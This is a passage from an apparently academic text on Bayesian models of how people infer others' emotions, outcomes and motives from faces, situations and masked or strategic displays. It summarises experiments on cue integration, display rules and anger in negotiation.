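Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, propose a formal model of how people combine a partner's decisions and emotional expressions to infer his *social value orientation*, meaning how he weighs his own payoff against the other player's. This orientation plays much the same role as the fairness weights in the model of Split or Steal, where an observer can infer the weights only from a single choice.

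### From an emotion to blame and character

People usually feel anger when they blame someone else for a bad outcome and regret when they blame themselves, so either emotion could help an observer work out what happened when nobody has explained it. van Doorn, van Kleef and van der Pligt (2015), in *Deriving meaning from others' emotions*, tested this with short stories. In one, a friend recalls having a car accident and shows anger, regret or no particular emotion while describing it. The story doesn't say who caused the accident. The 179 participants rated from 1 to 7 how responsible the friend and another person were for the outcome.

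| Emotion the friend showed | Friend responsible | Other person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.53 | 4.65 |
| None mentioned | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Regret | 4.62 | 3.39 |

When people had no information about the friend's emotion, they divided responsibility equally between the friend and the other person. They assigned more to the other person if the friend was angry and more to the friend if the friend was regretful, although they did not judge an angry friend significantly less responsible than one whose emotion they didn't know.

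Prior beliefs also mattered. In another story, 70 people read about a friend who dealt with a salesperson while collecting a new phone from a shop. They thought someone else had caused the friend's emotion more than the friend had, even when the friend showed regret (4.71 against 3.76). The gap was wider when the friend showed anger (5.82 against 2.61). Since the stories named the emotion, some of these effects may come from what "regret" means in English, and people might not reach the same conclusions from a face.

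People also infer character from reactions. In an earlier study by Hareli and Hess, which de Melo and colleagues describe, a person who reacted to blame with anger seemed more aggressive and self-confident than one who reacted with sadness. The appraisals that observers attributed to the person accounted for part of this inference. The reasoning is that anger suggests the person thinks something can be done about the problem, and someone who often thinks so is probably confident.

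Mauersberger, Hareli and Hess (2026), in *The effects of physical emotion intensity and perceived emotions*, applied this idea to faces that blend anger with sadness. When people had to label each face as one or the other, they switched from "sad" to "angry" at 53% anger for men's faces and 57% for women's. In a second study, the angrier people rated a face, the more dominant and less friendly they thought the person was. Looking angrier made men, but not women, seem better leaders, while looking sadder made people seem less dominant and less able to lead.

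Ratings of perceived anger and sadness, together with the gender of the face, explained 45% of the variation in judged dominance, compared with 14% for the actual proportion of anger in the blend. The same participants rated both emotion and dominance, so anything else that made a face seem forceful to them could have raised both ratings. Judgements of men and women differed less once the analysis accounted for perceived emotions, which suggests that part of the stereotyping happens when people decide what emotion they are seeing, before they judge character. But Mauersberger and colleagues did not measure the appraisals that might link emotion to trait, and people might simply associate angry faces with dominance.

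### Guessing a prize from a feeling

If Tom can't see the email, he has to infer the event itself. This is easiest to test with a wheel of fortune, where the possible events and their odds are visible. In the second experiment of their 2015 paper, Ong and colleagues showed 122 observers a stick figure spinning a wheel, then covered the wheel with a grey square. Eight sliders showed how happy, sad, angry and so on the figure felt about the hidden result. Observers rated how likely each of the three prizes was.

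For each prize, the model multiplies the prior, which is the width of the prize's sector, by the likelihood, which is the probability of the slider ratings if the figure had won that prize. The likelihood comes from the wheel equation. Maya's wheel has $25, $60 and $100 on equal sectors, and the equation predicts that she will be about 3.2 points happier with $60 than with $25, and about 2.5 points happier with $100 than with $60. Suppose her happiness slider is exactly at the level predicted for $60, and ratings scatter around the predictions in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure). The observed happiness is then about 10% as likely after $25 as after $60, and about 25% as likely after $100 as after $60. With equal sectors, this gives posteriors of 8% for $25, 74% for $60 and 18% for $100.

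The model repeats the calculation for the other seven emotions and multiplies all the likelihoods. Sector widths affect the answer twice, because they set both the prior and the average payout that each prize is compared with.

The researchers kept the equation and its scatter from the first experiment and fitted only one new number to the observers' guesses, a factor that widens the scatter, with a best value of 3.2. They explain it as extra uncertainty, because observers might have doubted the sliders, misread them or misjudged the odds. Another likely reason is that the model treats the eight emotions as independent evidence once the prize is fixed, although a happy figure will rarely also be sad or disappointed. The scatter is a bell curve, and the strength of its evidence falls with the square of its width, so a factor of 3.2 divides that strength by about ten. All eight sliders together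 therefore gave slightly less evidence than one typical slider would have given at the original scatter.

The model's posteriors correlated with observers' guesses at 0.806. To see how high a correlation they could expect, the researchers repeatedly split the observers into two halves and compared them, and the halves correlated at 0.895. The model therefore captured most of what the observers agreed on, although almost all its numbers came from different people doing the opposite task. The sliders made the task easier, however, because observers didn't have to work out the emotion first.

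### Guessing an outcome from a real reaction

In their 2018 review, Ong and colleagues noted that the research on Grace and Ethan assumed people recognise emotions perfectly from expressions. Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022) dropped this assumption in *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*. They cut 88 silent five-second clips from recordings of the final game of *Golden Balls*, divided equally among the game's four outcomes. Each clip showed one contestant just before and after the players revealed their choices. After learning the rules, 93 observers saw each clip with the size of the pot and guessed what both players had chosen. Because the contestants had played real games for real money, the researchers could check every guess.

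Observers were right 36.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and no one was right about more than 53% of the clips. They were right 54.1% of the time when both players had split the pot, but only 15.9% of the time when both had tried to steal and left with nothing. That is well below chance, and their most common answer in those cases was that the players had shared the pot. They could hardly tell winners from losers. Greater confidence went with better guesses about players who had split, but with worse guesses when both had stolen.

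The researchers explain these errors with a model that has two steps. First, the observer infers emotions from the clip. Then the observer asks which outcome would have produced those emotions:

P(outcome | expression) = average of P(outcome | emotions) over the emotions the observer might read in the expression

where P(outcome | emotions) ∝ P(emotions | outcome) × P(outcome).

One group of 135 people watched clips without knowing the outcome and rated 20 emotions. A separate group of 164 people read what had happened in a game, saw a photograph of the player from before the reveal, and predicted the same 20 emotions. The priors came from what observers in the main experiment thought other people would guess. The model had no parameters fitted to the observers' guesses.

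The model was right 33.9% of the time, close to the observers' 36.6%, and its concordance with their guesses was 0.87. It also made the same kinds of mistake as they did. In particular, it mistook players who had both stolen for players who had shared the pot. The emotions people saw in those players' faces were closer to what others predicted for sharing than to what they predicted for losing everything. The observers therefore erred because they had the wrong expectations about how such players would feel or how their feelings would show. The players may also have been controlling their faces for the cameras.

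A rival model assumed that observers know what faces each outcome produces and match the clip to the closest pattern. To build it, the researchers replaced the emotions people predicted from descriptions with the emotions people saw in players who had experienced each outcome. Its concordance was 0.66, even though the researchers tuned one of its settings to observers' guesses. If observers had known what players' faces looked like after each outcome, they would have made different mistakes.

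This is good evidence that observers' guesses follow from their expectations about feelings, including false ones, but weaker evidence that they work through emotions step by step. Nobody mentioned emotions to the 93 observers, and someone who believed that smiling players have usually shared the pot could make many of the same errors. Changing the rules could distinguish the two explanations, for example by adding a consolation prize for players who both steal. An observer who reasons through emotions should immediately expect different reactions, while one who relies on a learned link between smiles and sharing would have to learn a new link.

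## Combining a facial expression with its situation

Tom often knows what has happened to Maya and can also see her face. The two usually agree, but sometimes they don't, as when an Olympic champion cries after winning gold or a friend who has just lost his job smiles. An observer then has to decide how much weight to give each, which Ong and colleagues call *emotional cue integration*. Observers can sometimes explain a mismatch by changing their minds about what the person wanted, as Tom did when Maya's face fell at a pass. But Tom may know what Maya wanted and still be unsure what she feels.

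### Face first or context first

One long-standing answer is that the face should count for more than the situation. Researchers in the tradition of Charles Darwin and the psychologist Paul Ekman hold that facial expressions are universal signals of emotion. Some, such as Ross Buck, have argued that expressions evolved to communicate feelings and are therefore truthful. On that view, the friend who smiles after losing his job must be happy. Some experiments, including one by Nakamura, Buck and Kenny (1990), have found that observers do rely mainly on the face.

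In other experiments, context influenced observers more than the face did. James Carroll and James Russell reported in 1996 that observers often judged emotion by a written description of the situation instead of the face, and other researchers have found similar effects for background scenery and posture. The best-known example is *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (Aviezer, Trope and Todorov, 2012), which used photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. People could tell winners from losers when they saw the players' bodies, with or without the faces, but not when they saw only the faces.

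The researchers then put winners' faces on losers' bodies and the reverse, and people mostly judged the emotion by the body. They did not realise how little the face helped them. According to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), 53% of the people who saw both face and body said they had relied on the face. When the researchers only described the pictures to another group, 80% said they would go by the face alone, and nobody chose the body alone. Alexander Todorov compared intense expressions to music played so loudly that the speakers distort it.

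The result has held up fairly well. FORRT's entry on the paper lists a successful replication from 2018 and a mixed one from 2026. *I react to bodies but not faces* (Pillaud, Chassaing-Monjou and Cottin, 2026) reproduced the effect on judgements of how positive a player felt, but had only partial success overall in extending it to other tasks. The test reported for the 2018 replication compared winners' bodies with losers' bodies, so it supports the claim that bodies are informative more directly than the claim that faces are not.

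In *Thrill of victory or agony of defeat* (2015), Aviezer and colleagues coded the players' facial movements and found more smiling and more open mouths among winners. Observers still couldn't tell winners from losers, even when the researchers gave them accurate information about the difference. A face can therefore contain evidence that observers don't use, and a model of observers should give that evidence only as much weight as they do.

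These experiments don't settle how people weigh a face against a situation. A clenched fist is itself an expression, so Aviezer and colleagues were comparing two effects of the same emotion. Their photographs also came from unusually intense moments. Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, raise a broader problem with experiments that set one cue against another. Researchers often pair a very clear face with a very clear situation that contradicts it, which may lead people to ignore one of them. Which cue people rely on may then depend on the faces and situations the researchers picked.

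### The rule for combining cues

Ong and colleagues proposed that neither cue wins by default, and that observers give more weight to whichever is more reliable. Their rule follows from the causal graph of the observer's theory. Write *e* for the emotion, *o* for the outcome and *f* for the face. By Bayes' rule,

P(e | o, f) ∝ P(f | e, o) × P(e | o).

In the graph, the outcome affects the face only through the emotion, so P(f | e, o) is just P(f | e). Bayes' rule also says that P(f | e) is proportional to P(e | f) / P(e). Substituting this gives

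P(e | o, f) ∝ P(e | o) × P(e | f) / P(e).

The formula lets a researcher use people's judgments from each cue alone to predict their judgments from both. Dividing by the prior, P(e), prevents the observer from counting it twice. Suppose Tom thinks that 90% of people at a party are happy, and he learns two things about a guest, neither of which changes his estimate. He should still be 90% sure that the guest is happy. If he multiplied the two probabilities without dividing by the prior, he would become almost 99% sure.

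Suppose Tom judges how happy Maya is on a scale from 1 to 9 and initially thinks every level equally likely (a flat prior). From her situation alone, he would expect a 7, with his uncertainty forming a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 1. From her face alone, he would expect a 3. With bell curves and a flat prior, the rule gives an average of the two numbers, each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation.

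| Spread for the face | Weight of the situation | Weight of the face | Combined estimate | Combined spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (7 + 3) / 2 = 5 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/9 | (7 + 3/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 6.6 | 0.95 |

An ambiguous face barely moves Tom's estimate, and a clear one moves it halfway. Under this same rule, either the face or the context can dominate.

The last column is less intuitive because the combined spread is smaller than either original spread, however much the cues disagree. If both cues are equally clear, Tom becomes confident that Maya's happiness is about 5, which he would have thought unlikely given either cue alone. A real observer might instead suspect that he had misunderstood the situation or that Maya was hiding something. The rule can't represent these possibilities because it assumes that both cues have their usual meaning.

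### Testing the rule with faces and remarks

Ong and colleagues tested the rule in the last two of their 2015 experiments, using the wheel of fortune again. In Experiment 3, 465 people each watched ten spins. On a third of the trials they saw only the prize, on a third they saw only the player's face, with a grey square covering the wheel, and on a third they saw both. The researchers used software to make 18 faces, of which twelve varied in how pleasant and how activated they looked and six were ambiguous blends, such as sad with happy and angry. They paired faces with prizes at random, so a smiling face could follow the smallest prize. On every trial, people rated the same eight emotions.

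The researchers estimated P(e | o) and P(e | f) from the trials that showed one cue, combined them using the rule, and compared the predictions with people's ratings on the trials that showed both. They also tested two simpler models, which used only the face or only the prize. Experiment 4, with 150 observers, had the same design but replaced the faces with remarks such as "awesome", "yikes" and "meh".

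| Trials with both cues | Combined model | Face or remark only | Prize only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, all trials | 0.812 | 0.733 | 0.692 |
| Negative face, largest prize | 0.571 | 0.343 | 0.465 |
| Positive face, smallest prize | 0.667 | 0.678 | 0.297 |
| Remarks, all trials | 0.733 | 0.570 | 0.668 |
| Negative remark, largest prize | 0.784 | −0.147 | 0.775 |

The numbers are correlations with observers' ratings. The combined model did best overall in both experiments, but in the one that used remarks, its average error was not significantly smaller than the prize-only model's. The combined model had no setting for giving more weight to the face or the prize, so its success in Experiment 3 is good evidence that people used both.

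When the cues conflicted, people's ratings seemed to depend more on the positive one. With a smiling player and a small prize, the face predicted the ratings far better than the prize did. With a scowling player and a large prize, the prize was the somewhat better predictor, though not significantly. Neither face dominance nor context dominance predicts this pattern, but the combined model reproduced it without any special rule for positive cues.

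Ong and colleagues traced the pattern to *cue reliability*, which they measured by *entropy*. Entropy is low when a cue concentrates the observer's belief on a few possible ratings and high when it leaves many open:

H = −Σ P(e | cue) × log₂ P(e | cue),

where the sum runs over the nine points of the scale. It is zero for an observer who is certain of one rating and 3.17 bits for one who considers all nine equally likely. For negative faces the average was 2.66 bits, about the same as hesitating between six equally likely ratings. For positive faces it was 1.60 bits, or about three ratings. Large prizes likewise had lower entropy than small ones (1.99 bits against 2.39), and positive remarks had lower entropy than negative ones.

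The list of emotions may have contributed to this difference, since five of the eight words (sad, angry, fearful, disgusted and disappointed) were negative. Someone who sees a grin can confidently rate all five near the bottom of the scale, but someone who sees a scowl has to guess which of them apply. The researchers warn against treating positive dominance as a general rule, since negative cues could be clearer in other settings.

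The rule failed for the remark "dang." People rated the player's happiness at 2.66 out of 9 when they only heard the remark, and at 8.18 when they only saw a particular large prize. Given both, they rated it at 8.75, which is higher than any weighted average of the other two ratings. People presumably took "dang" after a big win as a joke or an exaggeration, so the outcome changed what the word meant. Representing this in the causal graph would require an arrow from the outcome directly to the expression, and without that arrow the rule can't represent sarcasm.

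### When the face adds little

The wheel experiment used few situations and artificial faces. Goel, Ong and colleagues repeated the test on 604 pairs of faces and situations from two books of photographs, in which professional actors posed reactions to short scenarios they had read. In one scenario, a biker comes out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. The actors seldom used textbook expressions. Le Mau and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, found that only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent and distinctive facial expressions in these photographs.

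About 840 people had rated the faces alone, and similar numbers had rated the written scenarios alone and the two together. Each person saw around 30 items and rated how intensely the character felt each of 13 emotions, including pride, shame and awe. Goel and colleagues averaged the ratings for each item and rescaled the averages to add up to 1 so that they could serve as probabilities. For the prior, they asked 44 people how likely they were to see each emotion in daily life.

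This time the situation alone predicted people's judgements best. Its correlation with the ratings of face and situation together was 0.865, compared with 0.840 for the combined rule and 0.660 for the face alone. Replacing the measured prior with a flat one made the combined rule slightly worse (0.832), so a bad prior doesn't explain why it predicted less well than the situation alone. The situation alone also predicted better than the combined rule in three further samples.

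The combined rule was better than the situation alone for amusement and happiness, and worse for awe, embarrassment, fear, interest, pride and shame. There was no significant difference for anger, contempt, disgust, sadness or surprise. The researchers point out that people report seeing happy faces most often and fearful faces least often. They suggest that observers use a face when they have learned from experience what it means.

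People also differed in which model matched them best. In the three further samples, it was the situation-only model for 59% to 77% of people, the combined rule for 20% to 30%, and the face-only model for 4% to 18%. When Goel and colleagues tested 110 people twice, two weeks apart, reliance on the situation and on the combination was moderately stable, but reliance on the face was not. People who relied more on the situation did better on a test of which emotions typically follow from which events.

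These results rule out a simple form of face dominance, but they are less damaging to the Bayesian account. Under Bayes' rule, an observer who sees a clear situation and an uninformative face should rely on the situation. The result that needs explaining is that adding the face made the predictions *worse*, even though the rule had already accounted for how vague the faces were.

The combined rule may have done worse than the situation alone partly because its inputs were ratings of how intense each emotion was, not how likely. An observer may be quite sure that the biker is both very angry and slightly disgusted. Multiplying intensity ratings exaggerates the differences between them. If the face and the scenario each give anger a share of 0.4 and three other emotions 0.2 apiece, the rule with a flat prior raises anger's share to 0.57, although an observer with both cues might still see the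 same mixture. Consistent with this, the combined rule correlated with the ratings almost as well as the situation did, but its average error (0.071) was close to that of the face (0.075) and far above that of the situation (0.042). When Goel and colleagues asked people how certain they were of each emotion instead of how intense it was, the combined rule and the situation-only model no longer differed significantly.

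The photographs also added little information to the scenarios. Each actor knew only what the scenario said, so the pose could reveal nothing about the biker's feelings beyond the actor's reading of the text. With the wheel, by contrast, faces varied independently of the prizes. In life, Maya's face is useful to Tom partly because she knows things about herself that he doesn't, such as how much she had counted on good news. A study of posed reactions to written scenarios leaves out most of this private knowledge, so it probably understates how much people use faces.

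Goel and colleagues conclude that people may expect the same emotion to look different in different situations, such as anger at a boss and anger at a reckless driver, which agrees with the case of "dang". An observer who expects this can still use Bayes' rule, but has to keep the outcome in the term P(f | e, o). The simpler formula leaves the outcome out of this term by assuming that an emotion looks the same in every situation. Without that assumption, a researcher could no longer predict the combined judgement from judgements of the face alone, and would have to find out what people expect each emotion to look like in each situation.

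### Real people on video

Ortega, Murai and Whitney (2025), in *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals*, suspected that the conflicting results came from the use of artificial faces, written contexts and still images. In three experiments, they instead showed a total of 944 observers clips from films, documentaries and home videos. Some observers saw a clip with the main character blurred out, some saw it with everything else blurred out, and some saw it unaltered. All of them rated how pleasant and how activated the character felt.

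The researchers tested both the Bayesian rule, here with a flat prior, and a plain average of the two cues that ignored how ambiguous each cue was.

| Experiment | Bayesian rule | Plain average | Character only | Scene only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still frames, separate groups (593 people) | 0.872 | 0.895 | 0.790 | 0.742 |
| Continuous ratings of video, separate groups (227) | 0.886 | 0.906 | 0.853 | 0.839 |
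| Continuous ratings of video, same people throughout (124) | 0.596 | 0.589 | 0.548 | 0.478 |

Combining the cues worked better than using either one alone, unlike in the study of actors. The scenes may have been less informative than written scenarios, which spell out what has happened and to whom. The character's body was also visible, and Aviezer and colleagues had found the body more helpful than the face.

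Support for weighting by reliability is more modest. In the first two experiments, a plain average matched the group's ratings slightly better than the Bayesian rule. The Bayesian rule did better, by 0.596 to 0.589, when the researchers predicted each person's judgements from that person's ratings of the separate cues. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny, and the plain average still fitted some individuals better. The two methods give the same answer whenever the cues are equally ambiguous, so only scenes with one clear cue and one vague cue can distinguish them. In the third experiment, the Bayesian rule also did better than versions that always gave one cue three quarters of the weight, and much better than one that followed the clearer cue at each moment.

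The third experiment improves on how Goel and colleagues compared individuals. They had predicted each person's judgements from other people's average reading of the faces, so someone who used faces but read them unusually could appear to ignore them. Ortega and colleagues avoided this problem for the ratings but not for reliability, because they measured a cue's ambiguity by how much observers disagreed about it, which may differ from how unsure any one observer felt.

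The rule also did not clearly predict how much observers agreed. It implies that judgements should be less scattered when people have both cues than when they have one. For the still frames, a plain average of the scatter for each cue matched the scatter of the ratings better than the rule's prediction did. For the videos, which did better depended on the measure of fit.

### How much a face reveals

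These experiments compare observers with other observers. They don't test whether faces reveal what people feel, which researchers have debated for decades. In a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues criticised what they called the common view, that each emotion has its own expression which anyone can read. They examined whether people usually make the expected face when they have the feeling (reliability) and whether they make it only then (specificity), and found that both were weak. For example, people scowl in only about 30% of cases of anger, and they also scowl for other reasons.

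An unreliable sign can still be useful evidence. Suppose people scowl 30% of the time when angry and 5% of the time when not, and that Tom thinks there is a 10% chance that Maya is angry (the 5% and 10% are invented). He should raise his estimate to 40% if she scowls but lower it only to about 8% if she doesn't, so a scowl is much stronger evidence than its absence. If people scowled 15% of the time when they weren't angry, perhaps because they were concentrating, a scowl would raise his estimate only to 18%.

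Much of the dispute since 2019 concerns how strongly a facial expression must be linked to an emotion to count as a signal of it. Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols reported in a 2021 meta-analysis that emotions are only weakly related to their predicted expressions. Zachary Witkower and colleagues replied that the two do reliably occur together. Both claims can be true, since a link can be well above chance and still leave most individual faces ambiguous. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025), a review of research on facial expressions, takes roughly this position, reporting general agreement that people are more likely to smile when happy than when not, but describing the relationship as weak and variable.

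Some of the strongest evidence that faces convey emotion comes from people reacting to videos. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used machine learning on 45,231 recordings from North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, far more detail than a contrast between pleasant and unpleasant faces. But a pattern that a computer finds in thousands of recordings may be of little use to an observer looking at one face, just as the tennis players' smiles were.

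Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, looked for facial movements that distinguish positive emotions from one another. They asked 163 Dutch speakers to recall a time they had felt each of 22 positive emotions and to tell the story alone in front of a camera. The participants then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most strongly, and software coded their facial movements. Smiling distinguished eight emotions, including elation and pleasant surprise. Nine others had characteristic movements that did not include a smile, such as a raised chin for determination, and five, including admiration, had no specific movements. Hope and inspiration both went with raised eyebrows, so an observer who noticed the eyebrows would still need to know the story to tell the two apart. The recordings show people remembering an emotion,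 which may look different from first feeling it.

For some emotions, an observer may have only the situation to judge from. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026), jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude appear to have no distinctive facial expression, and pride and shame show in the body but not in the face. In the study of actors, pride and shame were among the emotions for which the situation alone predicted observers' judgements best.

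*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) found little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania recognise supposedly universal expressions, and argued that people interpret faces through concepts they learn from their culture. If so, P(e | f) has to be measured separately for different groups of observers. It may also need to vary with the person being observed. *From seeing to showing* (2026), a review of brain research on how people produce expressions, reports that the same stimulus elicits very different expressions from different people, and from the same person on different occasions. Tom can therefore learn more from Maya's half-smile than a stranger could, because he knows how she usually looks when she is pleased.

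## Allowing for masked, strategic and culturally shaped displays

Tom knows how Maya looks when she is pleased, but she can also put on that look deliberately. Suppose her aunt gives her a scarf she would never wear, and she smiles. Tom, across the table, has to decide how strongly her smile suggests that she likes it. In most of the models so far, an expression depends only on the feeling behind it, and observers could assume that Grace's reactions were honest. But people at a family dinner often have reasons to control their expressions.

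*Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) treats regulation as a separate step between the emotion someone feels and the one they display. At this step a person may suppress a feeling, exaggerate it, replace it with another or invent one. In the paper's example, a student who is still sad forces a smile because a rival is present.

### Politeness, strategy and norms

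Maya smiles politely to spare her aunt's feelings. Small children do the same. *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing* describes an experiment in which preschoolers smiled more at an undesirable gift when they unwrapped it in front of the experimenter than when they were alone.

A strategic display benefits the person who makes it. A car buyer who glares at a fair price hopes the seller will lower it.

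Cultural norms can shape people's facial expressions even when they have no particular aim in mind. Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen called such norms *display rules* in 1969. These rules govern which feelings people may show, to whom and when. According to *Are you really smiling?*, a study of how people use emojis, the rules depend on who is showing the emotion, who is watching, whether the setting is public or private, and whether the emotion is positive or negative. For example, people consider anger more appropriate in men than in women.

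The three overlap, since most cultures have a norm of being polite about gifts. They are still worth separating, because an observer who sees through the display learns something different in each case. Tom learns from Maya's polite smile that she cares how her aunt feels, and the seller learns from the glare that the buyer wants a discount. Someone who is only following a norm reveals little about what they want.

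### What a public smile is worth

To allow for masking, the modeller gives the expression two more causes, the audience and the impression the person wants to make. The observer seldom knows what impression that is, so the model averages over the possibilities:

P(face | feeling, audience) = Σ P(face | feeling, audience, wish) × P(wish | audience),

where the sum runs over the wishes the person might have. Bayes' rule then works as before.

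Suppose Tom initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Maya likes the scarf. If she opened it alone, she would smile with probability 0.9 if she liked it and 0.1 if she didn't, so a smile would make him 90% sure that she liked it. But suppose that in front of the giver, 80% of people smile whatever they feel and the other 20% react as they would alone. The chance of a smile is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if she liked it and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 if she didn't. After a smile, Tom should be 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.82), or about 54%, sure that she liked it, only slightly more than his initial 50%.

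Masking does not make a frown less informative. Only the unmasked 20% frown, and they frown as they would alone, so Tom's belief that she liked the scarf falls to 10% in either setting. But he will see a frown after only about one in ten gifts, instead of one in two.

How strongly a public frown indicates disappointment depends on who masks their feelings. Someone who loves the scarf may not need to put on a smile. If only disappointed people do, a frown is weaker evidence of disappointment in public than in private, because some people who would have frowned from disappointment smile instead, while people who frown for other reasons, such as a headache, still frown.

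A third possibility is that Maya plans her expression like any other action. Suppose she gains 5 points if her aunt is certain that she likes the scarf, proportionally less if her aunt is less sure, and loses 2 points for showing something she doesn't feel. Suppose also that her aunt reads her face as if she were alone, so that a smile makes the aunt 90% sure that Maya likes the scarf and a frown 10%. If Maya dislikes the scarf, smiling is worth 5 × 0.9 − 2 = 2.5 points and frowning 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. By the noisy choice rule used for the maze walkers (with β = 1), she smiles with probability 0.88. If she likes it, smiling is worth 4.5 and frowning 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so she almost always smiles.

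| Who smiles in front of the giver | Chance of a smile if she liked it | Chance if she didn't | Belief she liked it after a smile | After a frown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking (alone) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 80% of people, whatever they feel | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 80% of the disappointed only | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Maya, planning her expression | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

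With these invented numbers, the three accounts hardly differ about smiles but differ a good deal about frowns. In the last row, a public frown is stronger evidence than a private one because Maya gives up her aunt's good opinion to make it. Asking observers about public frowns would therefore reveal more about which account they hold than asking about public smiles.

The planned version resembles the reputation term in the model of Split or Steal, where each player works out what an onlooker would conclude from her choice. Its predictions also depend on what the aunt knows about masking. If she allows for it as Tom does, a smile raises her belief to only 53%, so Maya gains less from faking one. Maya's chance of smiling at an unwanted scarf then drops from 0.88 to about 0.64, which makes smiles slightly more informative. A modeller has to decide how many rounds of this reasoning people go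 through.

### What a mask reveals about its audience

If Maya beams at her aunt and grimaces in the hallway, Tom learns that she dislikes the scarf. He also learns that her aunt presumably hoped she would like it. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *What do you really think?*, tested whether children make this second inference. In their stories, a fan goes to a game in which an old friend is playing, and the children aren't told which team the fan supports or which team the friend plays for. When the Tigers beat the Lions, the fan might, for example, look happy in front of the friend and sad as soon as the friend can't see. The children, who never see how the friend reacts, then say which team the fan supports and which team the friend plays for.

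In the masking model, suppose the fan's public face is based on the friend's feelings about the result 80% of the time and on the fan's own feelings 20% of the time. The private face is always based on the fan's own feelings. Either face matches the feeling it is based on with probability 0.9.

| Fan supports | Friend plays for | Chance of a happy public face | Chance of a sad private face | Posterior |
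|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers | Tigers | 0.90 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Tigers | Lions | 0.26 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Lions | Tigers | 0.74 | 0.9 | 76% |
| Lions | Lions | 0.10 | 0.9 | 10% |

Under these assumptions, the fan's public smile is better evidence of which team the friend watching plays for than of which team the fan supports. An observer who sees only that smile should be 82% sure that the friend plays for the Tigers, but only 58% sure that the fan supports them.

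In the first experiment, with 32 children, nine- and ten-year-olds identified both teams more often than chance, but seven- and eight-year-olds did no better than chance. Wu and Schulz suspected that the younger children had trouble reinterpreting the first face after seeing the second, so they showed another 32 children the private face first. In this order, seven- and eight-year-olds succeeded on both questions, but five- and six-year-olds did not. Each age group had only 16 children, but *Understanding Social Display Rules* (Wu and Schulz, 2019) reported five experiments with 211 children aged seven to ten, in which even seven-year-olds inferred what both characters wanted.

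Children may not need recursive reasoning about what the fan thinks the friend wants to solve this task, though Wu and Schulz argue that they do. The two faces always contradicted each other, so the fan and the friend were always on opposite sides. A child who worked out one team and assumed that the pair disagreed would get the other team right too. The experiments are good evidence that observers treat a public face differently from a private one. They don't show whether observers discount the public face by the right amount, because children were asked to pick a team but not to say how sure they were.

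### Spotting a fake

Observers who can tell which public smiles are put on don't have to discount all of them. In the version where 80% of people smile whatever they feel, only one public smile in nine is spontaneous. If Tom knew that Maya's smile was spontaneous, he should be 90% sure that she liked the scarf, and if he knew it was put on, he should return to his original 50%. But if only disappointed people put on smiles, knowing that hers was put on would make him certain that she disliked the scarf.

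People can detect some fake expressions. *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* (Hideg and van Kleef, 2017) reviews experiments in which adults reliably identified inauthentic expressions, and one in which even 19-month-olds did. The clues include awkward timing and facial muscles that contract more on one side than the other. Observers can notice these clues without knowing what the person really feels. In laboratory studies, people who gave fake smiles seemed less likeable and less trustworthy. Results from real workplaces are mixed, and one study of customers and service staff found that fake happiness made no difference to how customers rated the service.

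Some parts of a face may be better evidence than others. *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions* found that being watched affected some parts of the face more than others in a British sample, and suggests that evolution has shaped the lower face more strongly for communication. If so, Tom should give more weight to Maya's eyes and brow when her aunt is in the room, and more to her mouth when she is alone.

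### Anger as a bargaining move

Negotiators have a reason to fake emotions. If anger makes a buyer seem close to walking away, the seller may settle for less. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004), in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations*, tested whether anger helps a negotiator when the other side believes it. The details come from van Kleef's thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004).

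In the first experiment, 128 students each tried to sell a consignment of mobile phones to a buyer over a computer, bargaining over price, warranty and service contract. The buyer was a program that made the same offers to everyone. Between rounds, students read what they took to be the buyer's private notes, such as "this offer makes me really angry". The researchers stressed that the buyer didn't know anyone would see the notes, which made them equivalent to Maya's face in the hallway.

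| Buyer's notes | Average demand (out of 760 points) | Points conceded over six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 490 | 210 |
| No emotion | 540 | 173 |
| Happy | 553 | 122 |

Students who faced an angry buyer became angrier but still asked for less. This counts against simple contagion, as do the experiments with Ethan's smiles in the prisoner's dilemma. A second experiment, with 103 students, measured the inference that the researchers thought explained the lower demands. Students judged that an angry buyer had stricter limits than a happy one (8.27 against 7.29 on a 15-point scale). When the buyer conceded little, students gave up 240 points to an angry buyer and 73 to a happy one, and this judgement accounted for part of the difference. When the buyer made big concessions, the buyer's mood had no reliable effect on how much students conceded.

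In the third experiment, students received both the private notes and public messages that the buyer knew they would read.

| Private notes | Average demand after happy messages | After angry messages |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 465 | 532 |
| Happy | 541 | 522 |

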